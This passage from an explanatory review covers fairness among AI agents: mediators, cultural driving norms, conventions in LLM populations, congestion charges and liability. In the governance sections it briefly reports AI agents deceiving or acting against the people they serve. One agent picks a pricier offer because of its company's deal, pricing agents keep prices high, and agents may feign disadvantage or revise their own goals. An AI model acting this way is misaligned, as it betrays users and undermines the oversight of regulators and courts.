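| AgA (steers towards stable group outcomes) | 0.238 | 0.331 | 0.123 |
| Kim and Sycara's method | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

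In Cleanup, agents trained with the new method picked about as many apples as agents trained only on the average, and their worst-off agent did better than the worst-off agent under any other method. In Harvest, the new method also had the highest average return. Inequity aversion had a slightly lower Gini coefficient there, but its agents performed poorly, so they were equal partly because they all had little.

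A fixed weighting achieves much of the improvement in Coins and Cleanup. In Cleanup it scores 0.266 against 0.223, a small difference with only four runs. The extra steps for handling conflicts seem to matter more in Harvest.

Equalising the agents' scores in the coin game greatly reduces their total. If each agent takes only its own colour, every 16 coins give the green agent 15 points and the red agent 1. For equal scores, the green agent has to let the red one take 3.5 of the green coins on average. Each then gets 4.5 points, and the total falls from 16 to 9, a price of fairness of 44 per cent. Many people would probably accept some inequality to avoid such a loss, but a method that drives all returns to the same value doesn't allow that choice.

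### Mediators

Ivanov and colleagues leave the agents' rewards unchanged and add a *mediator*, a program that acts for any agent that agrees to let it. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator cooperates for both agents if both agree, but if only one agrees, it defects for that agent. The table shows one agent's payoff for each choice.

| | Other defects | Other cooperates | Other commits |
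|---|---|---|---|
| **Defect** | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| **Cooperate** | −5 | 2 | −5 |
| **Commit** | 0 | 7 | 2 |

Committing is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other agent also commits, so cooperation becomes an equilibrium even if no agent is altruistic. But the mediator also defects against an agent that cooperates without committing. That agent loses 5 points, even though it may mean well and never have heard of the mediator.

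Mediation is harder in larger groups. Suppose five agents can each put 1 point into a pot, which triples and is then split equally among all five. If all of them commit and the mediator contributes for everyone, each gains 2 points. An agent that stays out while the other four contribute gains 2.4. The mediator could discourage this by contributing nothing whenever an agent stays out, but a mediator that maximises its members' total will still contribute for the other four, because they then gain 1.4 each instead of nothing. Each agent therefore has a reason to stay out.

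Ivanov and colleagues found that agents sometimes refused to commit to a mediator trained only to maximise welfare, either to exploit the others or because the mediator didn't serve them well. They addressed this by adding constraints to the mediator's training that make committing worthwhile for each agent. The mediator also becomes more powerful if agents have to commit for several steps at a time.

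The researchers call the mediator fair because committed agents can expect at least as much as they would get alone. This is a low standard, because an agent that would get nothing alone could receive almost nothing from the mediator and still have no reason to leave.

Dodwadmath and Maghsudi's mediator has less control, since it only chooses which agent leads each round. Its explicit fairness goal is to make the worst-off agent's payoff as large as possible. In their version of chicken, if the leader goes straight, it gets 7 and the follower gets 2; if the leader brakes, both get 6. The table shows what two selfish agents would get over four rounds, calculated from these payoffs.

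| How the leader is chosen | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| A always leads | 28 | 8 |
| The agents alternate | 18 | 18 |
| A leads unless it is ahead | 25 | 20 |
| The same, with a possible transfer of points at the end | 24 | 24 |

Under the third rule, A brakes for three rounds to keep the lead, then goes straight in the last round because it has nothing left to lose. When Dodwadmath and Maghsudi trained agents under this rule, A learned to do this. The threat of a transfer made it brake in the last round too.

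The full method reached the best possible result for the worst-off agent in the game of chicken, with two players and with four, and came close in the prisoner's dilemma. It also did better than a fixed leader, alternation and voting in a resource-collecting game, where a fair choice gave each side 4 points and an unfair one gave one side 5 and the other 1. But followers in these games always respond in a simple, known way, and the threat works only if the mediator can take points from one agent and give them to another.

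### Selfish newcomers, hidden payoffs and people

Considerate agents may have to deal with a newcomer that nobody trained to be considerate. In the prisoner's dilemma with 1 added to every payoff, an agent with $a = 0.7$ does best by its own standard if it cooperates even with a known defector, although it gets 1 point each time and the defector gets 6. An agent with $a = 0.4$ does best by defecting against a defector and cooperating with a cooperator. The coefficient that worked best within a group in Cleanup could therefore be too high for dealing with strangers.

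Kim and Sycara's method has a similar weakness. An agent that has fallen behind a selfish newcomer avoids changes that would lower the average return. That average includes the newcomer's return, so the agent may be unable to punish the newcomer. The envious agents of Hughes and colleagues would punish it, and their experiment with one such agent among four ordinary ones is the most encouraging evidence on this problem. But such punishment requires a harmless way to impose a fine, which a self-driving car doesn't have.

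Most of these methods also require information about other agents' rewards. In the games of Hughes and colleagues, each agent sees everyone's recent rewards, and Kim and Sycara's agents share theirs. Rival companies may not want to share such data and would have a reason to lie about it. For example, under the product rule, an agent that reports half its true return doubles its own weight.

The test games make fairness easier in other ways. They have two to seven agents, and an apple is worth one point to whoever picks it, so nobody has to decide how to compare one agent's payoff with another's. Researchers vary the number of agents, the starting positions and the form of punishment, so Gini coefficients from different versions of Cleanup can't be compared directly.

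The experiments with these methods described above all took place in simulation, without human players. Carroll and colleagues' experiments with the cooking game show why that matters. Researchers could easily run a similar test in Cleanup by replacing one trained agent with a person who can pick apples, clean the river or do neither. They could then measure whether the other agents still do well and whether the person thinks the result is fair.

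## Whose norms should an AI system follow where cultures differ?

Japanese law requires drivers to stop for anyone waiting at a crossing without traffic lights. In the Japan Automobile Federation's 2024 survey, 87 per cent of drivers did so in Nagano prefecture, but only 32 per cent did in neighbouring Toyama. A self-driving car needs to account for this difference even if it always stops, because pedestrians in Nagano may step out expecting cars to stop, and a driver in Toyama may not expect the car in front to brake.

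### Rules, conventions, norms and moral claims

A *norm* is a shared expectation about how one should behave, which people maintain through approval, disapproval or sanctions, such as the angry looks a driver gets for not stopping at a crossing. Norms differ from written rules, such as the law on crossings, and from conventions, such as driving on the left.

One way to tell these apart is to ask what would happen if people's behaviour or attitudes changed. If all Japanese drivers switched to the right, keeping right would become the sensible choice. If nobody minded any more when drivers failed to stop, the norm would be gone but the law would remain. People who make a universal moral claim, such as "every pedestrian deserves the same consideration", think it holds whatever others do or approve of. Moral relativists disagree, because they think right and wrong depend on a culture's standards.

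Common behaviour isn't always a norm. Most drivers in Toyama may think they ought to stop and still not do it. According to *Vehicle yielding probability estimation model at unsignalized midblock crosswalks in Shanghai, China*, many drivers don't yield at marked crossings even though pedestrians have the right of way, and some speed up to discourage people from crossing.

### The Moral Machine

The largest study of how moral preferences about self-driving cars vary used a website called the Moral Machine, where visitors decided whom a car with failed brakes should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed nearly 40 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their ages and whether they were crossing legally.

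The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, so people chose the young about three times in four.

The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one covers Latin America and some places with French influence. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where people also more strongly favoured women and physically fit characters. People in countries with more economic inequality more strongly favoured characters of high social status.

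The clusters show how countries compare, but not how far apart they are, because the researchers rescaled all nine preferences to have the same spread. Rankings don't show how far apart countries are either. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* reports that Japan ranked first and China 116th for sparing pedestrians over passengers, but that preference was weak worldwide.

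Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, objected in the Quartz article that cars will rarely face such two-way choices. Awad and colleagues think that societies should agree on the answers in advance, however rare the cases are. They acknowledge that their participants were volunteers who may not represent their countries. A more serious problem is that the website offered no way to say that a person's sex or status shouldn't matter. In 2020 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray gave people that option, and most chose it. Some of the preferences recorded on the website may therefore come from the format of the question.

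### Cooperation with AI in Japan and the United States

Economic games with real money show what people do, which may differ from what they say. To compare Japan and the United States, Karpus and colleagues had 600 people in Japan play the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma that 604 Americans had played in the team's earlier experiments. They translated the instructions and kept the payments similar. The table shows the share of players who cooperated. For the trust game, it includes only second players whose partner had already trusted them.

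| | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

In the trust game, the odds that an American cooperated with an AI were 0.17 times the odds with a human. In Japan, the ratio was 0.65. The difference between the countries is statistically significant in this game but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

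People who had exploited an AI also felt more guilt in Japan than in the United States, rating it 2.5 and 0.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 6. Guilt may be what restrains Japanese players, although the study found only a correlation between guilt and restraint.

The results support the claim that Japanese players exploit AI less than American players do better than the claim that they don't exploit it at all. Japanese players cooperated less with the AI than with humans in the trust game, and the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a difference of the size it observed across the two games. If the difference between the countries carries over to traffic, people would take advantage of a car with the same courteous settings less often in Tokyo than in New York.

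### Writing norms in, learning them or asking

Engineers can write local norms into a system, for example as a list of how likely drivers in each region are to stop. Anyone can then read the list and object to it, but someone has to keep it up to date, and customs can change quickly. In the Japanese surveys, the national share of drivers who stopped rose from less than 8 per cent in 2016 to 53 per cent in 2024.

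A system can also learn norms by observing people. The simplest method is *behaviour cloning*, which Rahmani and colleagues describe as training a program to choose the action a human driver took in the same situation. It needs a lot of data, because a few examples don't cover everything a driver might meet.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, found a way for an AI system to learn a group's conventions from less data. Ten simulated drivers moved around a grid, gaining 1 point for each destination they reached and losing 5 for each collision with another driver. In 20 separate training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. A driver from one kind of group did badly when the researchers moved it to the other.

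The researchers then trained newcomers by reinforcement learning, with an added reward for matching 20 observed actions, two from each driver in the target group. These newcomers learned to drive on the group's side of the road. Newcomers that only cloned the 20 actions didn't become competent drivers, and those that practiced without the observations ended up on either side by chance. So few observations are enough because practice teaches the newcomer to drive, and the observations only have to show which of two workable conventions the group uses. The method assumes that the group's convention is worth adopting, which is reasonable for driving on the left or right.

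*Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates what people value by looking for a reward that would explain their observed actions. The agent then acts to earn that reward, even in situations it has never observed. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried this with 300 US adults who played a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Each player had a short walk to the onions and could pass some to a partner who had a long walk, but this left less time for the player's own soups. The 110 participants who identified as Latino shared 0.24 onions per soup on average, and the 190 who identified as White shared 0.14.

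The researchers trained a separate agent on each group's play. The agent trained on Latino players' games put more weight on sharing, in the original kitchen and in six new layouts. It also gave away money more often in a different task, after the researchers manually specified which features of the two tasks correspond. No people played the money task, so the agents' generosity there may not match either group's.

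The gap between the groups was less than half the standard deviation within either one, so a person's background is a weak predictor of how much they will share. Players who had received help from their partner in the second round also shared significantly more in the third. An agent that responded to how each person behaves would probably do better than one that relied on a cultural label.

The third method is to ask the people affected. Only this method directly shows what people think *should* happen, since drivers who don't stop may still wish that everyone did. But the answers depend on which options people are given, as Bigman and Gray showed, and on who takes part. Awad and colleagues hope that governments will follow their website with inclusive public consultations.

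### An agent that copies people copies their injustice

*Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2015) describes an experiment in which three Black and three White men took turns trying to cross a road while observers counted the cars that passed them. Over 88 trials, twice as many cars passed the Black men as the White men, and the Black men waited 32 per cent longer. The pattern may depend on the neighbourhood. *The Role of Race—and Brain Science—in Pedestrian Fatalities* (Denning) describes a later study that found no significant racial difference at a crossing in a low-income area.

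Suppose each driver stops for a White pedestrian half of the time and for a Black pedestrian a third of the time. If a driver stops with probability $p$, an average of $(1-p)/p$ cars pass before one stops, which is one car for the White pedestrian and two for the Black pedestrian. A program trained to imitate these drivers will learn both rates if its cameras pick up skin colour, and the better it imitates them, the more exactly it reproduces the difference. Hiding skin colour from the program may not be enough, because it could use the neighbourhood or clothing instead.

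Cars that use language models can have the same problem, according to *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026).

*Why we need biased AI* (2022) proposes excluding unwanted driving from the training data or giving it less weight. That works for speeding, which is visible in a single recording. Racial bias is harder to filter out because it shows only when recordings are compared. A recording of one driver passing one Black pedestrian looks much like the many recordings of drivers passing White pedestrians. Engineers could remove every failure to stop, but the car would then learn the written rule instead of the local custom. Oliveira and colleagues suggest monitoring an agent's output as well as its training data. For a car, that would mean comparing how often it stops for different groups.

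### Norms that AI agents form among themselves

AI agents can also develop norms that nobody taught them. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) trained simulated drivers only to reach their destinations quickly without colliding. The drivers developed seven familiar behaviours, including keeping to lanes and obeying traffic signals. Crowded roads and imperfect perception were crucial to this, probably because a driver who can't see everyone clearly benefits most when others are predictable.

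Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied conventions among 24 copies of a language model (*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 2024). The copies met in random pairs, and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy remembered its last five encounters, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round.

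Any letter would have worked equally well, but agents settled on some more often than others, even when their model had shown no preference at first. Choosing between Q and M, Llama 3.1 initially picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, but by an agent's third encounter this had risen to 56.3 per cent. This was partly because of how the model responded to two mismatches in a row. An agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. As M spread, more agents met others who used it, which spread it further.

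Testing an agent before it has interacted with any others wouldn't reveal this bias. The bias is harmless when the agents are agreeing on letters, but it would be harmful if they were deciding whose requests to handle first.

A few agents can also overturn a convention. The researchers added agents that always used the other letter and measured how many it took to convert the group. The share ranged from 2 per cent, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. A follow-up, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), examines how the pattern of contacts between agents affects both agreement and the group's vulnerability to such agents.

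Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions are spontaneous. They gave the game's instructions to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game in which the best move is to repeat a successful choice. The models may therefore be reproducing material about such games from their training data. Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models they questioned described a game against a single partner. If every agent stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would stick to different letters and the group would never agree. Prior knowledge of the game also doesn't explain why a minority can overturn a settled convention.

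The reply is convincing about how the group reaches agreement, but the models' training data may still shape each agent's choices. That possibility matters a lot to anyone who uses the models to study human societies, but less for predicting what AI agents will do, because agents in real use will have been trained on the same data.

Norms can also pass from one generation of agents to the next. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents played a game in which each could give resources to another, who received double the amount. No two agents met twice, but a donor could see how the recipient had recently treated someone else. After 12 rounds, the half with the higher scores survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. The experiment ran for ten generations.

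Donations rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell with GPT-4o, while Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little lasting improvement. All three models are now old, so their ranking matters less than how strongly the results depended on the first generation's donations. In the three Claude runs that became cooperative, the first generation gave away 50 to 54 per cent of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that didn't. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that initial donations must pass a threshold for cooperation to develop, but five runs are too few to establish one.

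Agents could also spend some of their own resources to reduce a recipient's resources. This option seemed to help the Claude groups, which almost never used it, but the Gemini agents punished others this way in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer. The same tool for enforcing a norm can therefore help one group and harm another.

### Three answers to the question

Suppose a company brings self-driving cars to the city in the earlier example, where one car passes a White pedestrian and two pass a Black pedestrian before somebody stops.

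One answer is that an AI system should follow local norms. People can more easily predict a self-driving car that behaves as they expect, and a company from elsewhere has no obvious authority to change how a city lives. Oliveira and colleagues add that a universal moral code for AI would be hard to construct because one culture may not accept what another does. But a car that copies local drivers will discriminate as they do. A defender can reply that a norm is what people expect of each other, and that most residents would condemn the bias if they knew about it. That is a good reply where most residents would condemn it, but it fails where the majority approves of the unequal treatment, much as many Moral Machine participants chose to spare people of high status.

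**An AI system could hold to a fixed minimum everywhere.** In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving proposed that cars facing an unavoidable accident must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. At crossings, the same rule would forbid cars to treat Black pedestrians differently, but a car that stops for nobody would also comply. If the minimum also requires cars to stop for anyone waiting, and such cars make up half of the traffic, the average number of cars that pass before one stops falls from 1 to 0.33 for the White pedestrian and from 2 to 0.5 for the Black pedestrian. The gap between them shrinks even though the human drivers behave as before.

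It is hard to decide which norms belong in the minimum. The German rule on age conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine, and a relativist would say that any such list imposes one culture's norms on others. A short list can also fail to protect some people. According to *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival*, drivers approach a crossing faster when a pedestrian doesn't make eye contact. A car that learned this habit would treat blind people worse, even if it never classified anyone as blind.

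**Those affected could decide.** People should have a say in the rules they live under, and Black pedestrians may know that they wait longer before any company measures it. But if all road users vote and most are content with the current situation, the minority loses. The city could give more weight to the votes of those who wait longest, or bar the majority from voting for unequal treatment. Somebody would have to set those conditions before the vote, and a ban on unequal treatment is itself a fixed minimum.

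The crossing case therefore favours a fixed minimum standard for whether a car stops and for whom. Much else can vary without wronging anyone, such as how long a car waits for a hesitant pedestrian, and local custom or a consultation is a better guide to these details than a rule written elsewhere. This doesn't refute relativism, because a relativist in a city that officially condemns racial discrimination can reach the same answer from the city's own standards. Relativists and supporters of a fixed minimum would disagree only where most people openly defend the unequal custom. More surveys wouldn't settle that disagreement, because measuring how many people approve of a custom doesn't establish whether they are right to approve of it. A company that can't accept the custom could still decide not to operate there.

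## Should fairness be built into agents or enforced from outside?

People can agree on what is fair and still not achieve it. In the example of two roads to town, an average trip of 45 minutes is plainly better than one of 60, yet every driver takes the short road and spends an hour travelling. People disagree about who should fix this: the companies that design the agents, lawmakers, whoever runs the road, or the agents themselves.

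### Four positions

Davidson and MacAskill (2026), in *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, argue that AI agents should care about people other than their users. They want agents to refuse harmful requests, but also to sometimes take helpful actions that nobody asked for, even if this makes the agents slightly less useful to their users. Their example is a delivery driver who notices that an elderly resident hasn't collected their post for days, and knocks to check on them. No law requires the driver to knock and no inspector would notice if the driver didn't, so the resident depends on the driver's own concern. Many people would rather have AI that does as it is told. In response to objections, Davidson and MacAskill favour virtues that depend on the situation over fixed goals that an agent pursues everywhere.

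Others would make the agent loyal to its principal and leave the protection of third parties to the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey human laws, and *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that they should do so even when instructed not to. Legislators rather than a company's engineers then decide what a principal owes to strangers, and anyone can read the law. The law may also have to enforce the agent's loyalty to its principal. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a user wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 but chooses a $450 offer because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would violate a legal duty of loyalty.

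Economists often prefer mechanisms, which are rules under which even a selfish agent does best by behaving well. These rules don't require anyone to know what an agent values or to trust the company that made it. Suppose several agents want the same hour on a server. Each submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder gets the hour but pays only the second-highest bid. An agent that values the hour at $12 can't do better than to bid $12. If it bids more, the only extra auctions it can win are those where a rival has bid over $12, and it would then pay more than the hour is worth to it. Bidding less can only lose it an hour it could have had for under $12. Charges also work on selfish agents, as do published sanctions like those in the governance-graph experiment, because both make harmful behaviour less rewarding.

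Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position Paper*, doubt that anyone can write the right rules in advance. They use the name *machina sapiens* for machines that learn and solve problems independently, and expect many companies' systems to meet on roads and power grids without a common designer. Even in one house, a car's battery software may restrict charging to make the battery last, while the wall charger's software maximises it when power is cheap. Li and colleagues argue that agents should be able to adjust their goals, compromise and form coalitions in response to each other. In their simplest example, an agent pursues its original goal minus a penalty for hoarding:

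$$J' = J - \alpha H,$$

where $J$ is the original goal, $H$ measures hoarding and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. If each hoarded unit is worth 1 to the agent, it keeps hoarding when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and stops once $\alpha$ is above 1. The agents' experience with each other can change the penalty over time, or replace it with a different rule.

### Would people ride in a car that might sacrifice them?

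A company that builds consideration for others into its product still has to sell it. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys in the United States about self-driving cars that must kill either pedestrians or their own passenger. In one survey, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

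Participants were less willing to buy a car that minimises casualties than one that protects its passengers. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying was 19 out of 100 for the car that minimises casualties and 50 for the protective one. They wanted other people to have the cars that save the most lives but preferred a protective one for themselves, which makes this a social dilemma.

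Most participants also disliked the idea of a law requiring every car to minimise casualties. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that the law could increase road deaths. Suppose a city would have 100 road deaths a year with only human drivers, 20 with only self-driving cars that protect their passengers, and 19 with only self-driving cars that minimise casualties. If half of the cars are self-driving and protect their passengers, 60 people die. If the law makes self-driving cars minimise casualties but reduces their share to 40 per cent, about 68 die.

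Later work makes the conflict look less severe. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that participants who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that minimises casualties, and that most cars carry only one person. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) put people in a virtual car and found that they generally spared the greater number. The experiment included a self-sacrifice condition, but participants were not risking their real lives.

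*What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) advises against drawing early conclusions from public surveys. That is sensible here, because participants were rating a product they couldn't buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues themselves didn't expect attitudes to stay fixed. The surveys show that people's moral views can differ from what they want to buy, but they are weak evidence of how many people would refuse to ride.

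### How a charge repairs a bad equilibrium

A charge can fix the two-road problem even if no car is designed to account for the delay it causes others. At the best split, with half of the 1,000 drivers on each road, one more car on the short road adds 3.6 seconds to each of 500 trips, or 30 minutes in all. If everyone values an hour at $12, this delay costs other drivers $6, so the road authority charges $6 to use the short road. Economists call a charge equal to the harm done to others a *Pigouvian tax*.

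Drivers on the short road save 30 minutes, which is worth exactly the $6 they pay, so nobody gains by switching. The average trip falls from 60 minutes to 45, the same as if every car were altruistic.

But no driver is better off yet. Half still spend 60 minutes, and the others spend 30 minutes and pay $6. The whole benefit is the $3,000 that the authority collects each day. If it gives every driver $3, they all gain.

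The charge also sorts drivers by how much they will pay for time. Suppose half of them would pay $20 to save an hour and the other half only $4. The first group takes the short road and comes out $4 ahead after paying the charge, because saving half an hour is worth $10 to them. The second group stays on the long road and gains nothing unless the authority shares the revenue. People with more money can usually pay more for the same half hour, even if they don't need it more.

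Nobody loses in this example because the long road never gets crowded, but real charges can leave people worse off. *Can Tolling Help Everyone* estimates that pricing all the lanes of a road would raise welfare by $2,400 per user per year but cost some users $2,390, while pricing half the lanes could help some users without hurting any. In a simulation in *Market Design for Tradable Mobility Credits* (2021), a road charge increased inequality when the authority kept the revenue. Even rebating the revenue equally may leave some people worse off.

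### Who paid for New York's faster roads?

Since January 2025, New York has charged most passenger cars $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at busy times. Vehicle entries fell by 11 per cent by October, according to the *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) from the MTA, the city's transit authority. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) uses Google Maps data to compare New York with other large US cities, and estimates that the charge raised speeds in the zone by 11 per cent. Speeds also rose outside the zone, because fewer cars were using other roads on their way to it.

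*The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, an earlier draft by the same team, estimated which people in private cars gained. The table shows daily totals, with time valued at $40 an hour.

| | Trips that pay the charge | Other trips |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 274,000 | 27.3 million |
| Average time saved | 2.8 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Value of all time saved | $0.5 million | $3.6 million |
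| Charges paid | $2.2 million | None |
| Net effect | −$1.7 million | +$3.6 million |

The average driver entering the zone would have to value an hour at $169 for the time saved to be worth the charge. Most of the benefit goes to people who drive elsewhere and save a few seconds each. The table leaves out the benefits of spending the revenue and the loss to people who gave up driving into the zone.

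The effects by income are less clear. The first version of the team's paper, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), sorted neighbourhoods into five income groups and found that trips into the zone from each group became 8 to 9 per cent faster. The 2026 version estimates an average gain of only 3.7 per cent on such trips, but still finds that speeds improved for neighbourhoods across the income range.

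A $9 charge is a greater burden on a low-income driver, even when speed gains are equal. Low-income residents can get half off after their first ten trips in a month. An eligible resident who drives in on 20 days a month pays $135 instead of $180, but one who drives in on eight days gets no discount.

In *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities*, Joseph, Gibbs and colleagues (2026) found no significant change in total visits to Manhattan in mobile phone data. But visits from the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods fell by 4.3 per cent, while visits from the richer half didn't change. By contrast, *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) found larger trip reductions in higher-income neighbourhoods. Both results can be right, because the second concerns travel across the city instead of visits to Manhattan. Neither paper shows whether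 people made fewer trips because they could no longer afford them or because, for example, they had found a good shop nearer home.

Compensating people who lose from New York City's congestion pricing seems affordable. Ren, Ji and Chow (2025) modelled people's travel choices in *Distributional welfare impacts and compensatory transit strategies under NYC congestion pricing* and estimated the loss from reduced access at about $240 million a year. The loss falls mainly on Upper Manhattan, Brooklyn and Hudson County in New Jersey, especially on people who can't easily switch to public transport or go elsewhere. A fare subsidy of about $136 million a year would offset the total loss to New York City residents. Ensuring that every group and county gained would require cutting public transport waits by one to two minutes, plus $100 million to $300 million a year.

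The charge raised $468 million after costs by October 2025. The MTA is using the money for projects such as new subway signals and an extension to East Harlem. These projects will take time to build and may not help the same people.

### Where each position is weak

Considerate agents can lose customers to selfish rivals, as the altruistic cars in the two-road example could. People may also exploit considerate agents, as they did in Karpus and colleagues' trust game. A law requiring the same consideration from every company would stop rivals from winning customers with selfish agents, although customers could still go back to driving themselves.

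Laws often come late. Cook and colleagues recount that the economist William Vickrey first proposed congestion pricing for Manhattan in the 1950s. Plans failed in 1977, 1987 and 2008, and the current one was approved in 2019 but didn't start until 2025. AI agents change much faster than that. An agent that only follows the law can also do harm that the law doesn't forbid, as pricing agents do when they keep prices high without an agreement to do so.

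Mechanisms need a harm that somebody can measure. Cars entering Manhattan are easy to count, but the count only roughly measures how much congestion each one causes. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) object that Manhattan's congestion charge costs private drivers much more than passengers in taxis and ride-hailing cars, who pay $0.75 or $1.50 a trip, although private cars are a minority of the traffic in the zone. Charging a delivery robot for every pedestrian it makes nervous would be even harder. Ranjan, Gupta and Singh (2025), in *Fairness in Agentic AI*, warn that agents may pretend to be disadvantaged to get more than they need. A selfish agent would have a reason to do this, but they offer little evidence that agents do.

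Goals that change are hard to audit. If a regulator approves a car in January and its goals have changed by June, the test results no longer describe the car on the road. Li and colleagues recognise that an agent that revises its own goals needs a standard for telling an improvement from a mistake, and that if it can revise the standard too, any change can count as an improvement. They therefore want limits on how far goals can change. Someone other than the agent would have to set those limits, which brings their position closer to the legal one.

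Their driving example also shows why such learning should start in simulation. Cars learn how closely they can follow each other, and "a minor fender bender might teach a valuable lesson about boundaries." On a real road, that collision would involve people in the other car who hadn't agreed to take part.

A charge works well for crowding because crowding comes from many small decisions that are easy to count. But a charge can't make an agent knock on the resident's door, so preventing harms and meeting needs that nobody measures depends more on how companies design their agents. A legal minimum can keep companies that do this well from losing business to competitors that don't.

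### Who is responsible when no single agent erred?

Suppose three cars from different companies meet at a roundabout, in a situation like one Li and colleagues describe. The first drives boldly but legally. The second predicts danger and stops suddenly, and the third, which expected the second to keep moving, runs into it. The crash injures a passenger even though each car may have done what a sensible test would require.

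Ordinary negligence law requires that somebody failed to take reasonable care. If nobody did, the passenger may get nothing. Product liability law requires a defect instead. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. But the person must still establish a defect, and an unlucky combination of three reasonable designs may not count as one.

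Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. This makes compensation easier to get because the victim is spared a long dispute between software companies, though somebody must still show that the car caused the accident.

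Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that another company's agent caused it, which is the likely dispute at the roundabout.

O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties on the agent itself. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains that an agent could have such duties without the full rights of a legal person, and compares this with Spanish law on entities that have no legal personality. The duties would give a court a standard for judging the agent's conduct. But an agent has no money of its own, so a person, company or insurer would still have to pay any damages.

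How companies share the cost of a crash affects whether they prevent the next one. Suppose a crash costs $90,000 and one company could have prevented it with a $10,000 change to its software. If three companies share the cost equally, each pays $30,000, so the change is worth making. If 30 companies share it, each pays $3,000 and none makes the change. A court could instead charge the company that could have prevented the crash most cheaply, but only if it can find out what each agent did.

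### Identity, logs and tests with other agents

Number plates let people trace a car to its owner, and several researchers want something similar for AI agents. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers that show others which AI system they are dealing with and can link to information such as its past incidents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and colleagues, also discusses ways to tie an agent's actions to a person or company, undo those actions and report incidents. In early 2026 the US standards agency NIST began consulting on how to apply existing identity standards to AI agents.

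An identifier shows whose agent was involved, and a log helps show what it did. At the roundabout, investigators would need logs from all three cars, with matching clocks, to see who reacted to whom. They would also need each car's predictions, because they couldn't tell from speed and braking alone why the second car stopped. The logs can reveal where passengers go, so a sensible rule would limit who can read them and how long companies keep them.

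*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) calls for testing AI agents together as well as alone. The cars at the roundabout could each pass every test on an empty track and still coordinate badly with one another. But the number of group tests grows quickly. Ten companies' systems make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and any software update could change the results. Regulators could reduce the work by testing each new system against a standard set of others, including a very cautious car and a very bold one.

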